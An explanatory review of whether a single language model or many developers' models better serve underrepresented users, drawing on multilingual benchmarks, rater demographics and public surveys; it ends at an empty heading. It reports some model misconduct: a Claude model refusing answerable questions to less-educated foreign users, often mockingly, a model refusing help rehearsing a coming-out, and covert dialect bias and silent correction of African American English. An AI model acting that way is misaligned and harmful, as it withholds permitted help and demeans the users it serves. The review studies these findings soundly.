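# One language model or many developers: how well each serves underrepresented and long-tail users

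## The claim, and where priorities enter a language model

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from an enormous body of text and then produces text, such as answers, letters, translations and computer code. A handful of companies make the models that most people use, and they cannot plan for every need. Suppose a widow in Central Java wants help with a letter to her late husband's uncle about a rice field they both claim. The letter should be in *krama*, the polite register that a Javanese speaker owes an elder, because everyday Javanese would be rude. Tens of millions of people speak Javanese, but very little of the web is in it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for mC4, a public collection of web text in 101 languages: 600,000 tokens of Javanese (a token is a word or a piece of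 one) and 2.7 trillion of English, or one Javanese token for every 4.5 million English ones.

Underrepresented users are people whose language, dialect, values or circumstances are rare in the text a model learns from, or rare among the people who decide how it learns. Long-tail users, an overlapping group, have needs that few others share, though there may be many such users in total. Researchers disagree about whether one model from one company can serve either group well.

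### The argument against a single model

In *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that a single language model cannot serve all users well. Their position paper, first posted in February 2025, begins with data. A model learns from a snapshot of text that leaves out later events and should mostly leave out private and copyrighted material. The snapshot includes small languages and dialects, but other text far outweighs them. Some of what matters most to a community, such as its unspoken rules of manners, is rarely written down.

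Feng and colleagues next argue that no single model is best at every skill. In November 2024, Google's Gemini led one public ranking of chat models, OpenAI's GPT-4o led another that focused more on question answering and mathematics, and a version of the Chinese model InternLM did best on a set of textual and algorithmic puzzles. Feng and colleagues expect that all three would do poorly on tests of small languages and dialects. This part of the argument has aged the most, because the rankings are two years old and newer models have replaced the winners. A model also doesn't need to come first on every test to be good enough for everyone.

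The argument about people matters more for the widow. Users differ in values and customs, and a model that learns mostly from a majority's text tends to repeat the majority's view. Feng and colleagues add a point about power, which is that whoever relies on one model relies on one team. Training costs so much, and companies disclose so little, that the teams have grown alike. They consist largely of big technology companies' staff, people with advanced degrees and members of a few demographic groups. Everyone else can use the resulting models but has no say in them.

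Feng and colleagues consider the ways a team could fix the gaps in its model and find a drawback in each. Retraining a very large model on newly gathered text is expensive, and private text should stay out of it anyway. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, can improve one skill but damage others, sometimes so badly that researchers speak of catastrophic forgetting. A company could also ask neglected communities what they need and invite their help, but commercial teams have "little to no incentive" to go far in that direction "without obvious profitable gains", presumably because a small or poor group may never repay the cost of serving it.

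They give no figures for this claim about incentives, and they describe the evidence as strongest for data and skills. Other researchers' findings are mixed. Ziems and colleagues report that Meta gathered preference judgements from some 15,000 people in five countries, which suggests that the company has some incentive. But Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, read the public documents of six leading model families and found none that had put such participatory or pluralist ideas into practice.

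Feng and colleagues instead want a combined system. Many groups would each build a model that fits their needs and budget, and software would join the models to return one answer, for instance by sending each question to the most suitable model. The widow's request would then go to a model made by Javanese speakers. Feng and colleagues concede that the plan has a large gap, because most people cannot train a model, and those whom existing models serve worst are the least able to. They suggest an automated agent to which a user would describe a fault in a few sentences. The agent would then gather data, train a small model and contribute it on the user's behalf. This would make it easier for people to contribute, but it would also hand many of the choices back to whoever builds the agent.

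### Two rival positions

In an appendix, Feng and colleagues respond to the view that developers should keep a single model and improve it through light fine-tuning or through retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the user's question. They reply that fine-tuning improves some skills while weakening others, that the model may not make full use of the documents, and that users still take no part. They grant that some future single model might represent everyone perfectly, but argue that combining existing models is more practical today and reuses work that people have already done.

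The other opposing view is that people could collaborate inside one model. Communities would pool their data, separate engineering teams would train separate parts, and many kinds of users would judge the answers. Javanese speakers would gain a say without a second model. Feng and colleagues accept that this is possible but prefer collaboration through many models, for three reasons. Open-source developers already share finished models. Hugging Face, where many of them do so, held 2,134,229 models in October 2025, up from the 1,261,059 that Feng and colleagues (2025) counted for their first version that January. Companies rich enough to host a shared training run have commercial reasons to keep their development closed.

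The number of uploaded models is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because we can't tell from it who made the models, whom they serve, or how many are light modifications of the same few companies' models. Secrecy is also a problem for an approach with many developers, since a company that won't open its training run may be just as unwilling to release a finished model for others to adapt. Some ways of combining models need only paid access to a closed one, which reduces this problem but gives contributors no say over the closed model.

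### How a model comes to be, and who decides

The dispute depends on where in the making of a model people's priorities are included or lost. This can happen at at least seven stages, and at most of them the widow can lose out without anyone deciding against her.

Developers start by collecting text, and most draw on Common Crawl, a monthly partial copy of the open web that grew from a crowdsourced list of addresses in 2008. It leans towards wikis, news sites, blogs and English. Engineers then filter it, because much of the web is repetition, noise or abuse. One such filter, CCNet, first identifies the language of each page. It then uses a small model trained on Wikipedia in that language to measure how unexpected the page's wording is, and discards pages that score too high. Ziems and colleagues point out that both steps fail small languages and minority dialects, because language identification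 is unreliable on them and the small model has too little text to train on. The text that passes a Wikipedia-based filter is mostly neutral, third-person prose like an encyclopedia's. Such a filter could easily discard a family letter in *krama*, the polite register of Javanese, just because the engineer who built it assumed that good writing looks like Wikipedia.

Base training turns the filtered text into a base model, which does little besides predict the next token. At this stage the developer decides how often each kind of text appears. Training improves the model's average success at prediction over all tokens, so if the languages appear in the proportions of mC4, a tiny gain in English outweighs any possible gain in Javanese. Developers can offset this by repeating scarce text, but someone has to ask for that, and 600,000 tokens is no more than a handful of novels.

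Fine-tuning then teaches the base model to follow instructions by training it on example requests paired with good replies. Whoever assembles the examples picks the tasks, and according to Ziems and colleagues, over half of model developers come from the US or China. Many collections reuse questions from existing tests. Others take their examples from a larger model, as Stanford researchers did when they built Alpaca from the output of GPT-3.5. Either way, the new model inherits an earlier choice of tasks. If the examples don't include a request for a respectful letter to a Javanese uncle, the model has to generalize from other tasks to write one.

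Preference training adjusts the model towards answers that people judged better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes its steps. Raters rank several answers to the same request. If more than one rater judged an answer, the developer pools their rankings. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the rankings.

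Raters work on terms that others set. For OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, Chalkidis concluded that the development team had most likely chosen the goals on the company's behalf, though in half of the cases the documents did not include this information. The early projects that described their hiring tested candidates partly on whether they agreed with the team's own ratings. A candidate with a different idea of courtesy could fail that test, and her view would then be missing from the data. Even if she passed, her ratings would be combined with everyone else's. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) note in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that developers average the ratings into a single reward model, where a preference that few raters share counts for little.

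Some developers now rely less on raters and more on written rules. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles. Ziems and colleagues trace the original 2022 list to sources such as the UN's declaration of human rights, the OECD and Google's AI principles, and note that the method moves decisions from many raters to the few people who write the rules and prompt the judging model. Outsiders can read written rules and object to them, but the rules can be very coarse. Under one principle, the model had to choose the answer least likely to offend "a non-western audience", a category that does not distinguish Java from Japan.

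The developer then tests the model, and the choice of tests determines what counts as progress. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 sets of test questions to a standard list of American occupations. Only 208 of the 923 occupations have at least one task with five or more questions. These include 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of the 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells training data to AI developers and so profits from showing gaps, though the pattern is unsurprising. The map also covers only occupations, so it leaves out uses such as private letters in Javanese. Test results also affect which training data developers choose. Ziems and colleagues describe a project called DataComp that adopted one kind of text filter because the resulting models scored higher on general benchmarks. When engineers choose the next model's filter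 this way, they give no weight to needs that no test measures.

At release, the company sets the price, the supported languages and how much users can change. Most users control little beyond features such as stored memories of past conversations, and they have few ways to find out what happened at the earlier stages. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers each year, reports that the average score fell to 40 out of 100 from 58 the year before. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and what happens after release. The 2025 edition added new indicators and scored some companies for the first time, which may explain part of the fall.

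### Who builds and who rates

There is little data on the development teams. Feng and colleagues support their claim that the teams are much alike by citing a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission report on the high-tech workforce from 2014 to 2022. According to TechTarget's coverage of the report, women made up less than a quarter of high-tech workers, compared with almost half of the US workforce, and their share had barely changed since 2005. Black and Hispanic workers were also underrepresented. Charlotte Burrows, who then chaired the commission, warned that developers "may not see the whole picture". These figures cover the whole US high-tech industry, not the much smaller group of people who train the leading models, and even a team that mirrored the American population would probably not include a Javanese speaker.

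More is known about raters, at least the early ones. According to Chalkidis, the first projects at OpenAI and Anthropic that disclosed such details used 30 to 40 raters, nearly all of them under 35 and highly educated. In one of the projects, most raters lived in Southeast Asia or the United States, so they included people from the widow's part of the world, but the company wrote the guidelines. Volunteers have also been unrepresentative. Over 13,000 people contributed to OpenAssistant, an open project that a German non-profit started in 2022, and 89.1% of them identified as male, with a median age of 26.

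Chalkidis found no comparable information for recent models, but journalists and unions have reported some. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the better-paid part of this workforce as professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with second jobs and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Other raters are poor. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 American data workers. Their median pay was $15 an hour, a quarter of them relied on public assistance, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

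Being a rater does not give a person authority, whether they are rich or poor. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a former content marketer under the pseudonym Katya. She worked for Mercor on a project whose managers would call the company behind it only "the client". On her next project, she judged a chatbot's conversations with people who seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practising English, including whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate. The learners had no part in that judgement, and Katya had not chosen the criteria.

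In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from two existing sets of ratings, and the majority verdict on what was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Because they chose whom to remove by inconsistency rather than background, the result shows that the selection of raters matters, but not that demography does. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) suggests that demography may matter less than critics suppose. Among 550 raters who picked the better course of action in short scenarios, the tendency to favour a given trait was steady across the groups that the researchers recorded. This is evidence against the expectation that a more varied workforce would transform a model's general conduct, but it does not help the widow much, because hardly any rater could read her letter.

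### Three questions that run together

People debating whether to have one language model or many often confuse three questions whose answers can vary independently: how many models there are, whether a model answers everyone the same way, and who makes the decisions.

Users already have a choice of models. Chalkidis's six model families come from five companies, but all six pursue the same broad goals of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, which go back to a framework that Anthropic researchers proposed in 2021, so their lists of priorities are nearly the same. Feng and colleagues correctly infer one team from one model, but a market with many models may still have only one kind of decision-maker.

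Developers can design a language model to answer everyone alike or to adapt its answers to the user. Leaving chance aside, a uniform model's answer is a function *f*(*q*) of the question *q* alone. A conditional model's answer is *f*(*q*, *u*), where *u* is the information the model has about the user, such as an instruction, a home region or a memory of earlier conversations. The conditional model still has only one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Asked how to address an uncle, it can recommend polite Javanese (*krama*) to a Javanese user and a first name to a Dane, whereas a uniform model has to recommend the same custom to both.

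People seem to want something like a conditional model. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that users often separate what an AI should do "by default" from what it should do "if requested", a difference that raters can't express by picking the better of two answers. But conditional models also have limits. They need a default for users they know nothing about, and someone has to choose it. They vary only in the ways their makers allowed for. And if a model never learned *krama*, telling it that the user is Javanese won't make it produce any.

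The number of models and control over the decisions can change independently. A company could let a community write the rules for part of one model's behaviour, or it could run a hundred specialised models and make every decision itself. The number and design of models affect whether the widow gets her letter, but if she doesn't get it, her ability to do anything about that depends partly on who makes the decisions.

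How well each approach works also depends on which users it is meant to serve. Feng and colleagues group "long-tail and underprivileged users" together, but a group can be small without being underprivileged, and one that lacks money, schooling or influence may be huge. Icelandic has fewer than half a million speakers, most of them in a rich country whose government and universities can pay for language technology. Javanese has well over a hundred times as many speakers, and most of them are far poorer. A small, rich group can hire engineers to adapt an open-weights model, which anyone may download, run and change, so a system that accepts contributed models suits it well. A large, poor group may be big enough to interest a company but still lack the computers, digitised text and trained people to contribute its own model.

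## Measurements of how well current models serve different users

Researchers test whether a language model serves people equally by giving it versions of the same task that differ in one respect, such as the language, the dialect or a description of the user, and comparing its answers. These tests show that current models still serve some users worse than others, although the gaps between languages have shrunk a great deal since 2023. The evidence on dialect, background and opinions is more limited, and much of it concerns models that companies have since replaced.

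### Gaps between languages

In the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026), the economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler compared the number of people who speak each language with the number of web addresses in it. Nearly half of all web addresses are in English, while some languages of poorer countries have hundreds of millions of speakers but very few web addresses relative to that number. Mahler infers that models are often too inaccurate to be useful in these languages, but he did not test any models. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, a joint pledge with companies that include Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, estimates that 3.4 billion people speak languages that today's models underrepresent.

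*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a study by employees of the language-services company RWS, compared 53 models in 30 languages, from English to Fijian. In one task, a model translated an English text into another language and then back into English, and three AI judges scored how much of the meaning had survived. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of the Common Crawl web archive. Languages with little text online scored far below the others, though the gap was narrowing with successive model releases.

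A model may be able to decode its own clumsy Fijian, so a good round trip doesn't guarantee that the text in the middle is good, and that is the text someone who wants a letter needs. In a second task, models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Linguists had written the sentences to test rules that English lacks, and had kept the ones that were hardest for current models. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means no mistakes, and most errors were ungrammatical sentences that models accepted. Models would do better on everyday sentences, but the result suggests that the widow in Central Java could not count on a model to catch the mistakes in her letter. Speakers of languages without a settled standard, such as Kurdish, may well fare worse, but Burkert and colleagues left those languages out.

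Models seem to read small languages better than they write them. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Google's older Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, but the models tested did notably worse at translating into African languages.

### Yoruba over successive models

Tens of millions of people speak Yoruba, mainly in Nigeria. For its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI worked with outside researchers to translate a set of multiple-choice science questions into Yoruba and four other African languages. OpenAI reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 27.3% of them correctly in Yoruba and 80.3% in English. GPT-4 scored 31.7% and 89.7%, and GPT-4o scored 65.8% and 94.8%. Guessing among four options would get about 25%, so the first two models did little better than chance in Yoruba. The gap between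 the two languages grew from 53 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 58 with GPT-4, because English scores improved more than Yoruba scores, and then fell to 29 with GPT-4o.

Anthropic's *Multilingual Support*, a documentation page that the company updates with new releases, gives Claude models' results on translations of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 58.5% correctly in Yoruba and 90.1% in English. Later versions of the page give only the ratio of the two scores. The table below shows that ratio for Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-priced model, and Haiku, its cheapest. The middle row comes from the 2025 version of the page and the last row from the current one.

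| Claude generation | Sonnet: Yoruba score as a share of English | Haiku: Yoruba score as a share of English |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (2024) | 64.9% | 46.1% |
| 4.5 (2025) | 79.7% | 52.7% |
| 5.5 (2026) | 93.6% | 87.0% |

For the strongest current model, Claude Fable 5.2, the Yoruba score is 98.5% of the English score. Even if its English score were no higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 90.1%, its Yoruba score would be about 88.7%, roughly 30 points above the 2024 result. So the Yoruba score has risen and the gap with English has nearly closed, at least on this kind of question.

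Some of the last jump may come from changes in the test. Anthropic switched to another version of the questions, Global-MMLU, and ran the newest models at their longest reasoning setting, which few users would pay for. It also excluded up to 1.7% of the questions, which safety filters had blocked or the model had not answered. New releases don't always improve on older ones. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* reports that the standard version of GPT-5 did slightly worse than OpenAI's earlier o3 model in all 13 languages tested, while the version that reasons for longer did slightly better in Yoruba and Swahili.

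The cheapest model matters most for poor users, since a charity or small company building a service for them will probably choose it. Haiku, the cheapest model, had the largest gap in every generation. In 2024 it lost more than half its score in Yoruba, answering only 37.6% of the questions correctly, and it still loses 13%.

*Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) offers a partial explanation of these gains. It compares models' scores in a source language with their scores in each target language. Models that did better in the source language also did predictably better in individual target languages, including ones with little text. If general progress were leaving some languages behind, this relationship would be weak for those languages. Some newer models did better than this pattern predicts, probably because their developers worked on transferring skills between languages.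 Both findings favour the single-model approach. A small language can gain from work that a company does for its other customers, even if companies have little incentive to serve small groups, as Feng and colleagues argue.

### Why the size of the gap depends on the test

When a model answers nearly every question on a test correctly in English, its scores in other languages can catch up simply because its English score has little room to rise, and this can hide a remaining difference. *XLGoBench* (2026) tested models on algorithmic problems of adjustable difficulty in English and six other languages. Models scored close to 100% in every language on the easy versions. Gaps appeared only at intermediate difficulty and were largest in Tamil and Telugu. A model that answers exam questions almost equally well in Yoruba and English may therefore still do worse in Yoruba on harder work.

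*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) reports a more controlled test. Five models from different companies read 150 professionally translated articles in 18 languages and answered the same questions about an article whichever language it was in. They always answered in English, so the test measured how well they read each language rather than how well they write it. The score, which reflects how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, averaged 0.456 for articles in English and 0.078 lower for 16 other languages, a loss of about 17%.

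Most of that loss appeared even in Portuguese, which has plenty of text online and scored 0.395. The 16 languages scored only 0.016 lower than Portuguese on average, and Swahili scored higher than Portuguese. The scoring method may explain part of the English advantage. A model given an English article can reuse its exact words, whereas a model given a Portuguese one has to translate and may lose points by choosing a synonym. The difference is still probably real, though modest. People who compared pairs of answers, without knowing which language each came from, preferred the one from the better-resourced language in 61.6% of the cases where they had a preference.

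Errors in the test can also look like errors in the model. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a task that leading models solved almost perfectly in English. In French, GPT-5 lost 17.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 15.2%, sometimes more than in Swahili or Telugu, although the models did quite well in Russian. French is unlikely to be the harder language for them, and the researchers trace distorted results to bad translations and details of the scoring. Models also don't always do best in English. In *Multilingual large language models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026), they did better in several Romance languages than in English, though they did worse than people in all of them.

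A translated test keeps the questions its original writers chose. MMLU draws on American exams, so even a perfect Yoruba translation doesn't test models on the questions Yoruba speakers ask. Some newer tests use local questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes results on INCLUDE, whose questions come from regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages. For *Global PIQA* (2025), more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote everyday commonsense questions by hand, and over half of the examples in its local part refer to things like regional food and customs. The leading models of 2025 did well overall, but on a second, translated part their accuracy differed by as much as 68% between languages. That figure compares extremes and is a poor guide to performance in a typical language, but the gap still matters to people who speak the lowest-scoring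 language.

None of these tests measures whether a model is useful to the person asking. Price is one reason a good score may not be enough. AI companies usually charge developers by the token, and the software that divides text into tokens often cuts African languages into smaller pieces than English. According to *The African Language Tax* (2026), the same content takes 1.85 times as many tokens in Yoruba as in English with one of OpenAI's tokenizers, and 7.37 times as many in Amharic. AI companies can reduce this ratio. For Amharic, it fell from 9.67 in Meta's Llama 3.1 to 3.05 in Llama 4, and it is 2.47 in Google's Gemma 4.

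Many people face barriers to using a language model before they ever pay for tokens. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that a 5-gigabyte mobile data package costs more than 15% of an average person's total budget in low-income countries. In May 2025, internet users in rich countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in the poorest countries. Language is only one cause of this gap, so a better model alone would not close it.

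### Dialects

A score for a whole language can hide large differences among its speakers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a commonsense test in Slovenian on which several leading models lost nearly half their accuracy when the questions were in a regional dialect instead of the standard language. That drop is much larger than the average drop from English to other languages in da Silva and Eicher's test. A model might likewise handle everyday Javanese well but fail at *krama*, the polite register the widow needs.

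Most research on dialect concerns African American English, and much of it measures how models judge its speakers. The best-known example is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, which Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They showed models texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the writers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, convicted them and sentenced them to death more often. The models tested ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and all are now obsolete.

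In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026) paired tweets that had the same intent but differed in dialect, and measured which stereotypical traits models attached to them. The bias was stronger when a model was given both tweets together than when it was given each separately, and stronger still when a label named the dialect. Fine-tuning reduced the bias for some traits, but the improvement did not hold consistently in side-by-side comparisons. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants makes that kind of comparison, so tests that give a model one text at a time may understate the harm.

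A model can be biased against a speaker, serve that speaker poorly, or both. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) concerns poor service. A model may turn the dialect into standard English without telling the user, which would spoil a song lyric or a message to a friend. Preference training may be one cause, because *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found biases against African American English in reward models.

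### Stated education, English fluency and origin

Information about the user can also make a model's answers worse. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small model Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, placing a short biography of an imaginary user before each one. The biographies varied the user's education, country and fluency in English, while the questions stayed the same. The paper compared the results with the models' answers without a biography.

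On questions that tempt people to repeat popular misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude and Llama were all less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers of English. The drop was largest for users who were both. On school science questions the differences were smaller, and for GPT-4 they were not statistically significant. Country of origin mattered less than education. Among highly educated users, GPT-4 and Llama did about equally well for Americans, Iranians and Chinese, while Claude did significantly worse for Iranians.

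Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when it saw no biography. GPT-4 and Llama showed no such increase. The researchers read Claude's refusals and judged 43.74% of those given to less educated users to be condescending or mocking. Some imitated broken English. Claude had the knowledge to answer questions it refused, because it gave other users the answers it withheld from some of these users on subjects such as anatomy, women's health and nuclear power.

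Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that few people introduce themselves this way. A language model wrote most of the biographies, and such biographies tend to be caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. The questions were also all in English. Several newer generations have since replaced all three models, so we can't infer from this experiment how current ones behave.

The experiment still matters for the choice between uniform and conditional models because these three models adapted to users in a way that served some unusual users worse, although adaptation is supposed to help them. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations can learn a user's schooling or nationality without being given a biography, so developers need to test whether this information improves the answers or only makes the model respond as if the user were less capable.

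### Opinions and values

Tests of knowledge have a right answer, and tests of opinion don't, so researchers compare a model's answers with those of a population. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues set the pattern in 2023 with *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans by the Pew Research Center, and compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 demographic groups. For each question, they took the probability that the model gave to each option and compared it with the share of a group that chose that option. Their measure of agreement is

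*A* = average over all questions of [1 − *W* / (*N* − 1)]

where *N* is the number of options, in order from one end of the scale to the other, and *W* is the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest amount of shifting, in steps along the scale, that turns one set of shares into the other. Suppose that half of a group is "very" worried about crime and half "somewhat" worried, on a four-point scale, and that a model always answers "very". Half of the model's weight has to move by one step, so *W* is 0.5, and agreement on this question is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83.

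The models' survey answers differed from those of most groups by about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers only a little closer to that group's. Models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated and richer Americans. The groups that the models reflected worst included people over 65 and the widowed. But most users don't ask a model to choose from a fixed set of survey answers, and a model that picks one when forced to might present several views in conversation. The surveys were also American, and the models were retired long ago.

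*One Model, Many Personalities*, by the localization writer hilaryan (2026), describes Anthropic research from July 2026 that found that the values Claude expresses in ordinary conversation depend on the language used. In English and Russian, Claude tended to be rigorous and to question the user's assumptions. In Hindi it was warmer, in Arabic it was brief and deferential, and in Indonesian it tended to carry out the request without mentioning its own uncertainty. Some of these differences may suit local manners, but an Indonesian who isn't told that an answer is uncertain still gets less information than an American.

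People within one country also disagree about what makes a good answer, and models reflect this disagreement poorly. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each example. Scores from language models and reward models matched the human ratings less well where raters' tastes diverged, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. A reward model that has learned a consensus will misjudge an answer that some people love and others dislike, and a minority's favourite answer often divides people in this way.

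### How much choice different companies' models offer

An underserved user may gain little by switching models, because current models often give similar answers to open-ended requests. Jiang and colleagues also gave more than 70 models 100 such requests from real chats, including one for a metaphor about time, and took 50 answers from each model. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists. A score of 1 means the same meaning, and answers to unrelated requests score about 0.1. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival Chinese and American companies, even used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may therefore add less variety than it seems to, which is a problem for the combined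 system that Feng and colleagues propose.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-analysed part of the data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found a smaller effect. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Pairs with different ideas, such as one answer comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, close to the low end of the range between models. Pairs in the original study still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some excess similarity remained.

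In a newer set of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. However, people have made the same comparison since Heraclitus, and neither team measured how varied human answers would be. Users can also get some variety from the models they already have. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for a metaphor from a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, although the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. All the original requests were in English, so neither study shows whether models would give such similar answers in Javanese.

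How much a second model helps with factual questions depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two models each get a fraction *p* of questions wrong and their errors have correlation *r*, the chance that both fail on a question is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). If each is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both fail on 4% of questions. With a correlation of 0.5, both fail on 12%, so checking one model against the other protects a user much less.

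*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They did so more often if they came from the same developer or shared a base architecture, which supports the case for a variety of developers. But agreement was also higher among more accurate models. This may be partly because some wrong answers are nearly right, and accurate models are especially likely to choose those when they err. If the trend continues, though, the best models' answers will become less and less independent of one another.

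Models differ more in their command of small languages. *Nsanku* (2026) tested 19 models on translation in Ghanaian languages. The best model averaged 26.88 points, roughly double the median model's score of about 13.67. The best open-weights model, a version of the Chinese Kimi K2, reached 20.87. All of these scores are low, and no model was both good and consistent across the languages. A language's number of speakers did not reliably predict how well models translated it. Some of the texts were scripture, and the quality of the reference translations may have affected the scores.

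Switching helps only if some existing model is good enough, and if none is, that does not prove another team could do better. Regional developers sometimes produce the stronger model, and Stanford HAI reports that an Arabic model outscored GPT-5.1 on one set of tests. But *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which tested models as tutors of African languages, found that models adapted for those languages did worse than the general models they started from. The researchers suspect that the adaptation relied too heavily on code, mathematics and machine-generated text. The adaptation was also meant for people who already speak African languages, whereas the pupils in this test were English speakers learning them.

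## Surveys and public consultations: what people ask for and what developers do with the answers

Test scores can identify where a model serves people badly, but they don't measure what those people want from it. Researchers have tried to find out through surveys, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand members of the public how a model should behave. Respondents agree on broad aims, such as truthfulness, more than critics of single models might expect, but they agree less on what those aims mean. The developers have mostly decided for themselves how to use the answers.

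### What 1,500 people asked for

Much of the evidence comes from PRISM, a collection of survey answers and chatbot conversations that Hannah Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. They surveyed 1,500 English-speaking online workers from 75 countries, including samples from Britain and the United States that matched the census. In one question, they asked people to imagine giving a model its core principles and to describe, in two to five sentences, how it should behave.

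In June 2026, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale published an analysis of these replies, which they sorted into about fifty values. Almost half of the respondents (49%) asked for truthfulness. The next most common requests were for a model that is friendly or caring (23%), useful (22%), polite (22%) or protects people from harm (21%). Eighteen percent said that a model should not push its users towards an opinion. The exact figures depend on judgement. When two people independently sorted the same tenth of the replies, their agreement score was only 0.49, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

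Respondents meant different things by truthfulness, so one model may not satisfy them all. Many just wanted correct facts. Some wanted to see every side and judge for themselves, others wanted claims backed by experts or reliable sources, and a few wanted to hear things that are unpopular or politically incorrect. A model that sticks to expert consensus, for example, will disappoint a user who suspects the experts of hiding something.

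Respondents disagreed on some points. Of the 229 who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 57% were in favour and 33% against. Of the 162 who mentioned restrictions on what a model will say, 65% wanted them and 23% didn't. One critic of restrictions had asked a model for help rehearsing coming out to a transphobic parent, and the model refused. A cautious rule that suits most users blocked a request that few people make but that may matter a great deal to those who do.

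A conditional model, which adapts to the user, could settle some of these conflicts. About 12% of respondents asked for customisation, and only 1% rejected it. A separate model for each country would settle fewer, because wishes also seem to vary within countries. Men were about 12 percentage points less likely than other respondents to ask for a friendly or caring model, and people with graduate degrees were more likely to ask for truthfulness. Answers also differed by region, with Nordic respondents 19 points more likely to want customisation. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had no hypotheses in advance and tested many combinations, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

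PRISM covers more countries than most such surveys, but it still missed most underrepresented users, since everyone in it knew English and did paid tasks online. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say the respondents came from only one country in Africa and two in South America, but they don't explain how this fits with the total of 75 countries. Only one reply in 1,500 asked a model to honour elders, the value closest to the Javanese widow's need for a respectful letter. Others may care about it too, because the replies averaged 40 words and gave whatever came to mind first, and people rarely ask for what they take for granted.

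People also don't always choose what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read 50 of the PRISM conversations, all with models that companies have since replaced. Twelve answers contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two conversations, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases are very few, but they show how preference training could make a model less truthful even when its users ask for the truth.

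### When several answers are acceptable

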